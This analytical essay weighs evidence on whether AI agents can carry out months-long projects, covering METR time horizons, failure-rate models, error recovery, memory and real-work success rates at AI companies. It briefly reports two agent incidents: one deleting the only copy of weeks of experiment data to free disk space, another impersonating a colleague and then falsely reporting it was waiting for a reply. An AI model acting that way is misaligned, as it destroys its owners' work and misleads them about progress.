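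The middle column matters more for planning over months. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implies roughly a 15% chance of completing a month-long task. That is about twice the success rate of METR's baseliners, half that of the 50% group and a fifth that of the 80% group. Depending on which row is right, AI either passed people on tasks this long in February 2026 or was still far behind. All of these figures come from extending curves well beyond the tasks anyone attempted, and the human and AI curves come from different task suites.

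The post is right that a 50% pass mark has no special connection to human ability. But it would be strange to say that an agent can do a month's work if it succeeds only 7% of the time, even if METR's baseliners could do no better. An employer choosing between a person and an agent would want to know how often a well-paid professional finishes that kind of project, and we can't estimate that rate from METR's data.

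## What changes between a day's task and a goal pursued for months

A months-long goal has more steps than a day's task at which an agent can go wrong, so agents that make fewer mistakes will get further. The agent also has to remember decisions from weeks ago, learn the job while doing it, and keep going without knowing whether the work is on course, which a day's task hardly requires. A forecast that extends time horizons from hours to months is therefore only partly right to treat a months-long goal as a longer version of a day's task.

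The AI Futures Project points out that people don't seem to have time horizons of this kind. A programmer who can write short programs can also write long ones, because memory, organisation and planning turn a big project into a series of small ones. If AI systems acquire those general skills, the step from days to months could be short. Without them, better accuracy on day-long tasks may not be enough for goals that take months.

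### A constant risk of failure

The simplest explanation for why AI does worse on longer tasks is that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human time. Toby Ord proposed this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Statisticians call the risk at each moment a hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model:

success = 2^(−t/h)

Here *t* is the task's human time and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 12-hour half-life completes half of its 12-hour tasks and a quarter of its 24-hour tasks. Ord's rationale is that a task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the task. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't be relied on to do two days' work.

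A working month is 13.9 half-lives for this agent, so its chance of success on a month-long task is about 1 in 15,000. METR's logistic curve gives the same agent a chance of about 15%.

In 2025, Ord found that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. The constant-hazard curve predicts an 80% time horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was fairly close, at 0.25 (15 minutes versus 59). For Claude Opus 4.6 it was only about 0.125, though careless failures on very short tasks explain much of that gap.

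Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out. It adds one parameter, κ, that lets the risk change during a task:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the risk of failure stays constant throughout the task, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For METR's human baseliners, it was about 0.37. Taken at face value, these values mean that people who get through the start of a task rarely fail later, while AI models keep failing at a higher rate. Stronger models had a lower risk overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

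Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026 because of these results, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. They did not settle which curve should replace it, since the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven, though the logistic did slightly better overall. The table applies each formula to an agent with a 12-hour time horizon.

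| Human time | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 92% | 82% | 73% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 18% | 30% | 38% | 35% |
| 167 hours | 0.006% | 3.5% | 16% | 15% |

The choice of curve doesn't affect the date when an agent reaches a 50% horizon of one month, since that depends only on how fast *h* grows. But it strongly affects how many month-long projects agents can complete before then, and how much longer they take to become reliable. If horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99% reliability at any given task length about four years after 50% reliability under the constant-hazard model, and nearly six years after under the logistic curve in the table.

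### Why the curve can mislead

A success rate that falls slowly with task length doesn't prove that the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on the hard half of its projects and 100 hours on the easy half. On 12-hour tasks, it succeeds at 12.5% of the hard ones and 92% of the easy ones, or 52% overall. On month-long tasks, it almost never completes the hard ones but completes 31% of the easy ones, or 16% overall. These figures are close to those in the logistic column, even though the agent's hourly risk of failure is constant within each project.

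However precisely METR measures a logistic or Weibull curve, the curve can't by itself rule out a risk of failure that rises during each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it applies to METR's curves in general.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the risk is constant, two runs at a one-hour task expose the agent to as much danger as one run at a two-hour task. The chance that both short runs succeed should therefore equal the chance that the long run does. If the risk falls with time, the second hour of the long run is safer than the first, so the single task would have to be longer than two hours to be equally dangerous. Zhao's formula is:

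chance that two runs of length *t* both succeed = chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × *t* succeeds

The shape parameter *k* describes what happens within a task, whereas Hamilton's κ describes the curve across all tasks. If the risk is constant, *k* is 1 and the two lengths differ by one doubling. They differ by more if the risk falls and by less if it rises.

Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk in any model. For the strongest models, the typical difference was only about 0.4 doublings in TH1 and 0.5 in TH1.1, which suggests a rising risk. The evidence for a rising risk is strongest for five models in TH1. In TH1.1, it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks whose human times METR actually measured.

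A rising risk of failure could mean that early mistakes make later ones more likely, or that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for AI, even if agents don't get worse as they work. To tell which, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths, which METR's suites don't do. Nobody has yet shown that an agent that gets through its first day on a project is less likely to fail on the second.

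### Accuracy at each step

Some researchers count steps instead of human time. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and any error is fatal, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is:

steps = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

An agent that is 99% accurate on each step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With the same odds, it can complete 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and about 6,900 at 99.99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on an ordinary benchmark, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that progress on short tests can appear to stall while the length of tasks AI can complete grows exponentially.

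The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same, and the same researchers tested that assumption. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, yet the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free after 15 turns.

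The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Some models were less accurate at turn 100 even with an error-free history, so the length of the text was part of the problem. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models almost overcame the effect of length, but not the effect of earlier errors. The researchers suggest that because a model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

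Reasoning before answering removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. At an 80% accuracy threshold, GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432, while large models that answered without reasoning could do six at most. GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 additions.

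If a month-long project requires one important decision per minute of human time, it has about 10,000 steps, and an agent needs 99.993% accuracy at each step to have a 50% chance of making no errors. GPT-5 was close to that on simple sums in 2025. Real projects have much harder steps, and the agent has to make its own plan. But it can also go back and correct mistakes, which this calculation leaves out. An agent that caught and repaired 99% of its errors would need only about 99.3% accuracy at each step for the same odds.

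### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The agents in the best recent data are far from repairing 99% of their errors. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs on software repairs, computer terminal tasks and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first decision in each run that was wrong given the evidence the agent had and that led away from any solution. After this first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

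In the step arithmetic, repairing 30.5% of errors would extend a 69-step horizon to only about 99 steps, and extending it tenfold would require repairing 90%. Errors also cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one, as agents built on their earlier mistakes. Their runs averaged only 10 to 33 steps. A project lasting months would give an agent far more time to build on a mistake, but also more time to find it.

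Agents often have the information they need to find a mistake but don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error began 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, information contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover. It also relied on an AI model (Claude) for the annotation.

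Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to get a web address from a colleague called Alex Turner through an office chat program. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A more accurate model might have avoided the first error, but any agent that checked who had received the message could have recovered.

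Restoring the agent to a saved state after a failure would not fix most of these problems. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent would have been enough in 35 runs.

### Splitting the project

People rarely do a month-long project as one unbroken chain of steps. In the Planned Obsolescence post that uses the tickets example, Cotra argues that longer projects are easier to divide. A simple browser game that takes a day to make has separate parts, but they constantly affect one another. A month-long project divides more easily, and one that takes several years of work nearly always has to be divided.

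Cotra doubts that time horizons still work as a measure for tasks of several weeks, or above roughly 100 hours. METR's tasks took a team about as long as a single person because they were too short to divide. On longer projects, a team and a single person can take very different amounts of time, and an agent might need a horizon only as long as the longest piece of the project.

Splitting a month's work into day-long pieces does not by itself stop errors from accumulating. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent with a 12-hour half-life has a 63% chance of completing an eight-hour piece. A working month has about 21 such pieces, so the chance of completing all of them on the first try is still about 1 in 15,000.

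The benefit comes from checking each piece before the next one begins. If a checker catches every failure and the agent gets up to four independent attempts at each piece, the chance of completing a piece rises to 98%. The chance of completing all 21 is then about 67%, whereas the same agent's chance would be close to zero if the project were not split and checked this way.

Both conditions are hard to meet. An agent's attempts at a task aren't independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's runs had the same result far more often than independent runs would. If 5% of eight-hour pieces are ones an agent always fails, a 21-piece project has only a 34% chance of containing none of them. Somebody would have to do any such pieces for the agent or redesign the project to avoid them.

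Checking is difficult too. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in an agent's run, and the best found it in only 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. The models' accuracy fell as runs got longer. A small model the researchers trained for this task did better. When it chose the best of several attempts, success on one terminal benchmark rose from 82% to 90%, though the gains on the other two were only about 3 points. Developers can therefore train models to check work, but they may have neglected this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, found about 1.4 times as much work on coordinating many agents as on helping agents recover from errors.

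Some work can't be divided into short tasks. A mathematician who spends a year on a hard conjecture can't list the subtasks in advance, because each failed approach determines what to try next. The design of a large system is also hard to divide. If planning how to divide a six-month project takes two months, as Cotra guesses, the required time horizon falls only by a factor of three, or 1.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, AI systems could do the project about six months sooner, but they would still need to handle a two-month task.

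### Memory beyond the context window

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. If a person reads, writes and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, a month comes to about 1.2 million, only slightly more than the million-token windows that developers offered in 2025. But agents use many more tokens. Wang and colleagues note that runs of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, exceed 20 million.

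The agent or its scaffold therefore has to decide what to keep. It can summarise old text, write notes to a file or search its records later. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that memory can't grow without limit during a long run, so the agent must keep compressing it and forgetting some of it. The agent may drop a detail that looks unimportant and then need it a month later.

Agents also overlook details from documents they have read. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a survival game, agents read the relevant instructions early on but later missed details and left out the last steps of long procedures. A longer context window doesn't guarantee that a model will use what is in it.

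GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with memory features, which is strong evidence that some apparent failures of planning are really failures to carry information forward. But the games are short, so we can learn little from this result about which facts an agent should keep for months.

Software projects are unusually easy for agents with poor memories, because the code, the tests and the list of open tickets record most of the project's current state, and a new agent can read them. They are less likely to record why a customer rejected the first design, or which supplier promises dates it can't keep. An agent running a business would need to write such things down before it knew they were important.

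### Learning on the job

Remembering a project is different from getting better at working on it. A newcomer to a project, like METR's outside contractors, loses time learning it, but does most of that learning once and then works faster for months. An agent that starts each session with only its notes may have to relearn part of the project every time.

*Continual Learning in Transition* similarly distinguishes the ability a model has on release from what it gains while working. Ordinary benchmarks measure the first. A months-long goal depends on both, because nobody starts out knowing everything the project will require. In the adding experiment, the non-reasoning models got worse with repetition, whereas people usually improve with practice.

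Agents can learn from experience when a task is easy to repeat. *The Horizon Gap* describes SEAgent, a system that learns unfamiliar software by trial and error on tasks it generates for itself. An agent can try a menu thousands of times, but it can't practise a product launch that way. The AI Futures Project considers learning from a few examples a basic human advantage, because AI systems have needed very many.

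How much this delays long-range planning depends on how much of a job is new. A model that has learned from thousands of software projects may need to learn only what is specific to the current one, and good notes might be enough for that. In original research, notes are a much weaker substitute for learning.

### Slow or missing feedback

Agents recover best when their environment makes a mistake obvious. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software agents often missed their own errors but recovered because failing tests and error messages exposed them. Agents doing terminal tasks noticed more of their errors but got less helpful feedback and stayed stuck. *ASIWorld* found a similar pattern. Every agent that began to starve eventually found food, and every agent that tried to build on an invalid site eventually found a valid one. The same agents prepared poorly for later stages of a job when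 no error prompted them.

Months-long goals often lack quick feedback. A shop that chooses the wrong market may get no clear sign of the mistake until it has half a year of sales figures, and by then many later decisions depend on that choice. Slow feedback also makes it harder to use reinforcement learning on choices such as which research direction to pursue, as Newsroom America notes in its summary of METR's November update.

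Two of the tests that Kinniment and colleagues report in that update measure this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show a weakness in judgement, but it may not grow with the length of a project, since a model that chooses poor research questions would do so on the first day.

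A manager can sometimes replace slow feedback with faster signals, such as by asking ten customers about a design before building it. An agent could do the same, but it would have to realise it needed the information. The ability to seek feedback is therefore at least as important as the ability to respond to it.

### Goals that change

When the online shop's owner decides to sell abroad, the developer has to work out which finished parts still serve the new goal and discard the rest, and may also have to argue against the change. METR's tasks, by contrast, are self-contained and have fixed instructions. In its January 2026 note, METR says most months-long human work requires collaboration, and none of its tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person.

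This makes the meaning of a very long horizon unclear. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job without a manager. The first would be much easier, but METR can't tell from its tasks which one a three-year horizon would mean.

Staying on course can also conflict with adapting. Wang and colleagues suggest that a written contract, fixed at the start, would catch many failures, because a checker could compare each action with it. In 13 of their 95 runs, the fault arose while people or agents were setting the goal and its limits, before the main work began. But if the owner may change the goal, somebody must be able to change the contract, and the agent has to tell a legitimate change from its own drift. There is very little evidence on how well agents do this over weeks.

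### Agents that work for days or weeks

The most impressive long jobs so far have been software projects with exact specifications. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser, wrote a C compiler (which translates C code into machine instructions) and moved a huge game to another platform. Each would take one person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' time horizons would suggest, and Cotra concludes that agents already have horizons above 100 hours on work specified this precisely.

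Cotra doesn't say how much people intervened in these projects, so they are weak evidence that the agents can work independently. People had also settled the hardest questions before the agents started. A C compiler has a published standard and other compilers to compare it with, and the original version of a game shows what the new one should do. The agents could divide the work, check each part and try again, so conditions were nearly the best possible for the arithmetic above.

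Claude's 30 hours of work on a chat app show only that an agent can keep running. Vending-Bench is better evidence of independence, because the agent manages a business without a person making its decisions. Every model in the original Vending-Bench study had runs that went off course.

Everyday work needs more supervision than the showpiece projects suggest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that people at OpenAI often have to watch research agents closely, because work that looks finished can still need substantial correction. A project can therefore run for weeks while people find and fix many of the mistakes. To judge whether an agent is pursuing a long goal by itself, researchers would need to record how often people stepped in and assess whether the project would have failed if they hadn't.

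### Ability and disposition

A time horizon measures how well an agent does on tasks it is given, not its disposition to pursue a long goal. That disposition includes whether the agent keeps trying when the work gets dull or difficult, and whether it takes on long-range goals that nobody has assigned.

A tendency to stop early is easy to confuse with a lack of skill, in people as well as in AI systems. METR's baseliners often gave up on long tasks, but few would conclude that professional engineers can't work on a project for more than a few hours. OpenAI's o1 also abandoned tasks too early, which may have reflected a tendency to stop rather than a lack of skill. Developers might correct that tendency with training or a scaffold that prompts the model to continue, and measured horizons could then rise quickly without much change in underlying ability.

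An agent can also be able to plan over months without being disposed to pursue long-term goals of its own. A company could use such an agent to run a six-month project, even if the agent had no aims beyond the project and stopped when told. The danger of AI pursuing harmful goals without human direction depends on both ability and disposition, and a forecast based on time horizons predicts only when AI will have the ability.

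An agent can persist with an assigned task and still harm its owner's longer-term interests. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation. The agent finished its task, and the test scored the run as a success.

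## Whether the test results carry over to real work

An automatic test can pass work that the person who needs it would reject. The agent that deleted weeks of computation to free some disk space still got a passing score on that run. METR's time horizons also depend on automatic tests, so they probably overstate what agents can do in a real job. For research tasks inside AI companies, the overstatement seems to be a factor of about 5 to 15. It varies a lot between kinds of work, and for some kinds a time horizon may not be a useful measure.

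### Passing the tests and finishing the job

In August 2025, METR measured part of the gap between test results and real work by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but human reviewers found none of it ready to add to the projects as it stood. The code often did its main job but had too few tests of its own, poor formatting or other faults that a maintainer would want fixed. Such code counts as a success when a time horizon is calculated, even though it needs more work. The model is old and the sample is small, so the result is not a reliable guide to how current agents would do.

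Automatic scoring is one of five differences between METR's tasks and real ones that METR listed in its original paper. Witkin quotes the list in arguing against METR. METR's tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with. Few of them limit the agent's resources, and few penalize a single mistake. The surroundings mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them. The developer of the online shop, by contrast, needs agreement from both the bank and the retailer, has a fixed budget, can lose real orders through one bad update, and may find that a supplier has changed its prices overnight. Lee adds that people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a finished task was done well.

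METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and scored every task of a minute or longer on them. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, because METR itself says the messier tasks are closer to real work.

He has a point about the level of ability, but the 30% figure describes models from early 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour. A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the tasks are. METR found that models were improving about as fast on the messier half of its tasks as on the cleaner half, so messiness seemed to shorten horizons without slowing their growth. But even METR's messiest tasks came with written instructions and a scoring program, and a months-long project often has neither, so the finding may not apply to such projects.

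Witkin also worries that models have seen the answers. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could check 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks without public solutions. Memorised answers would raise models' test scores without making them more useful at work. When METR used only the private tasks, the results suggested a modest effect for most models, though Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%. That check would miss a private task whose answer is online. Still, a 40% cut is small compared with the gaps that the AI companies' own data suggest.

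### Other kinds of task

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to measuring tasks by how long they take people. The time people need to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, but the time they need to answer a question depends on the subject, the reasoning involved and what they already know. Marcus and Davis suspect that one set of such tasks could be chosen to take people 30 seconds on average and another to take 20 minutes, with GPT-4 getting half of each right. METR's figure of four minutes for GPT-4 would then depend on which tasks it happened to choose. They also ask where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent about five years on "Hallelujah".

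Later evidence supports part of this. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, and GPT-4's horizon falls in that range. Outside that range, the time a task takes humans does help predict how difficult it is for AI in METR's mixture of tasks, but a different mixture could give a very different horizon.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) tested whether its earlier results carry over to benchmarks from other fields. The best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes on science questions, maths contests and competitive programming, close to the roughly 100 minutes on METR's own tasks. Those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve clicking through websites and desktop programs, though they were growing at a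 similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled more slowly, about once every 20 months.

Human time was a poor measure of difficulty for questions about videos. Models could answer more than half the questions about hour-long videos, but this isn't a one-hour horizon in METR's sense. A question about a long film may concern a single scene, so the film's length is a weak guide to the question's difficulty.

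These estimates use rougher data than METR's own tasks, and METR advised treating each one as noisy. Together, they suggest that growth rates carry over between fields better than horizons do. Marcus and Davis are right that a software horizon can't be applied to another field without adjustment. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, a large correction for any forecast of general office work.

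### Success rates inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies now give agents thousands of real tasks, and the companies have begun to publish how often the agents succeed. Most of these tasks are still software work, but nobody designed them as tests.

OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026, covering January to July. It sorted tasks by the estimated time a human would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose at several task lengths. However, the figures excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, and a success could include human help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had at least one human intervention.

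In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents complete tasks on their own:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition of the intern probably explains the difference. The intern does well-defined tasks under a person's direction, and OpenAI didn't say that it succeeds most of the time.

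Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from its November report that were published by TechRadar and by the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
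| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves finished models | 25% |

Some of this spread may come from differences in task length, since checking on a training run is probably a shorter job than writing serving code. The order is still a problem for extrapolating from METR's chart, because METR tests mostly software work and agents did worst here on building software.

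OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so a change in the success rate may result from a change in their choices. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this may explain part of the improvement since March. If researchers learned that agents were bad at serving code and stopped asking for it, the success rate would rise even if the model stayed the same. Researchers who come to trust agents may also give them harder and vaguer jobs, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI's September post described staff delegating more high-level and longer tasks over the year, so its figures may understate the improvement.

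Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led". According to Infobae, this share was 26% in August 2026. Claude led a task if it could do most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. Because the 26% is a share of work rather than a success rate, it can't be converted into a time horizon.

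### Is 50% too low a bar?

METR's best-known figures are also based on a 50% chance of success. Marcus calls this a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, his response to METR's May 2026 chart. He argues that unreliability is the main problem with current AI and that a chart of 50% horizons doesn't address it. He adds that tasks of a day or two make the models look better than they are, because software engineers may oversee projects that last months or years.

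How much progress a forecaster sees depends heavily on the success rate used to measure time horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon was a record when METR published it, but the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models.

METR does not set the required success rate as high as 99%, partly because that would take about 300 very different and almost faultless tasks in each range of task lengths.

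An agent that often fails can also be worth using if its work is quick to check. Suppose an agent has a 35% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a person checks the result and does the whole job after a failure. If checking takes one hour, the person spends 6.2 hours on average instead of 8. If it takes four hours, the average rises to 9.2. The agent saves time only if checking takes less than 2.8 hours. OpenAI's researchers evidently find their coding agents worth using. When asked what they would trade to keep them for three months, they gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount.

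This defence works for an agent with a supervisor. An agent that pursues a goal for months without one needs to be right far more often, because its chance of overall success falls with each task in the chain. Marcus is therefore right about such agents, and a forecaster should look at their 80% horizons or higher. The 80% horizon can also be easier to measure. By Naam's account below, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, when its 50% horizon was already too long for METR to measure reliably.

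### Naam's minutes-long horizons

The technology investor and author Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks overstate AI's ability at real work by a factor of more than 30. He compares two estimates of the 80% horizon.

One estimate comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five additional points on the index, so a model's score can be used to make a rough estimate of its horizon even if METR hasn't measured it. The other estimate comes from the companies' own data, from which Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini Argon. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times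 as long, and six hours for Google, or 41 times as long. Naam adds that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates real task lengths by more than 100 times.

OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check. On a scale of doublings, the middle of the two-to-four-hour group is 2.8 hours, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour group is 5.7 hours. METR's kind of logistic curve, drawn through those two points, gives these horizons:

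| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The curve gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, the same as Naam's figure. The exact match is partly luck, because Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools, and this calculation makes no such adjustment. But his claim that the 80% horizon is only minutes long seems a fair reading of the data, which also give a 50% horizon of more than two hours.

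However, the 80% figure lies far below the two-to-eight-hour tasks it is based on, so a small change in success rates on those tasks changes it a lot. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would rise by only eight minutes. Both of Naam's figures are also in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with human time. If OpenAI's tasks are like METR's in this respect, agents that do well on 9-minute tasks will do nearly as well on 30-minute ones, so the exact point where success falls below 80% means little.

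**Ambiguous requests.** Colleagues sometimes ask for things that are unclear or impossible, which METR's testers try to avoid. Suppose 15% of OpenAI's requests fail for such reasons, whatever their length. The October success rates on the remaining tasks would then be 54% and 41%, which gives an 80% horizon of 33 minutes and a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours. Bad requests at that rate would therefore be enough to halve the 80% horizon. Naam made a similar adjustment and reports that uncertainty about its size doesn't change his conclusions much.

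METR's human times are for skilled people who are new to a project. OpenAI's are estimates of how long "a human" would take, and if that human is an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, the two scales don't match. On four issues from METR's own software, contractors took an average of 80 minutes longer than the maintainers. Adding 80 minutes to OpenAI's 16-minute horizon raises it to 96 minutes and shrinks the gap from 33-fold to between five- and sixfold. Naam knows about this problem and cites an estimate that experts can be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a gap of about threefold. Four issues are very weak evidence for such a large correction, but METR's agents performed on them roughly as the contractors' times would predict.

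The nine-hour benchmark figure is estimated from an index, not measured. OpenAI's 16 minutes is one-fifteenth of the four hours that Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is an older model from a different company, so this comparison probably understates the gap.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The table supports him at 80% success but much less at 50%, where the five-month doubling time is close to the four months on METR's chart. Agents at OpenAI got much better at long tasks while their implied reliability on short ones barely changed. This pattern could be real, or it could come from researchers giving agents vaguer requests as they trusted them more. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap OpenAI found between real tasks and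 METR's.

### Work that needs judgement

A forecaster can adjust for vague requests and unfamiliar code. Adjusting for work that only an expert can judge is harder, because developers have less to train AI systems on and researchers have fewer results they can count.

The models that Kinniment and colleagues tested scored philosophical arguments worse than people did and designed no test of AI ability that METR's staff found useful. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That bar is evidently lower than being useful to METR. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, and two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

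In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% of the points. In an earlier, smaller attempt, Epoch researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed every task he tried from his own job.

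In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's capability index. None met the standard for an employee. A score of 65% can't be converted into a success rate or a time horizon, because it doesn't mean that the model finished 65% of the tasks. A research plan that earned most of the points could still miss a flaw that would make the project fail, or it could need only an hour of editing.

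These benchmarks are well known, and models have had a chance to improve on them. Hong and colleagues suggest that results on ordinary benchmarks look better partly because researchers pick tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the tests. Planning a research project is also much closer to pursuing a goal for months than fixing a bug is.

OpenAI's researchers give similar evidence about who comes up with ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the text-prediction stage) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas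 they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

### How large a discount?

A discount here is the benchmark horizon divided by the real-work horizon at the same success rate. The table collects the estimates for research inside AI companies. For 50% success, it uses the writer Benjamin Todd's benchmark estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which Naam cites. Naam doesn't state the success rate for that estimate, but the estimate is too long to fit his own 80% figures. The last column adds 80 minutes to the real-work horizon, in case the companies' times are for insiders.

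| Comparison | Benchmark horizon | Real-work horizon | Discount | Discount with 80 minutes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 80% success | About 6 hours | 9 minutes | 41 | 4 |
| OpenAI, 80% success | About 9 hours | 16 minutes | 33 | 5.5 |
| OpenAI, 50% success | 30 to 40 hours | 2 h 13 min | 14 to 18 | 8 to 11 |

The 80% rows depend almost entirely on whether the 80-minute figure belongs in them, so they are a poor basis for forecasting long tasks. The 50% row is steadier. A discount of about tenfold seems reasonable for AI research and software work, with a plausible range of fivefold to fifteenfold. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings, and the range is 2.3 to 3.9 doublings.

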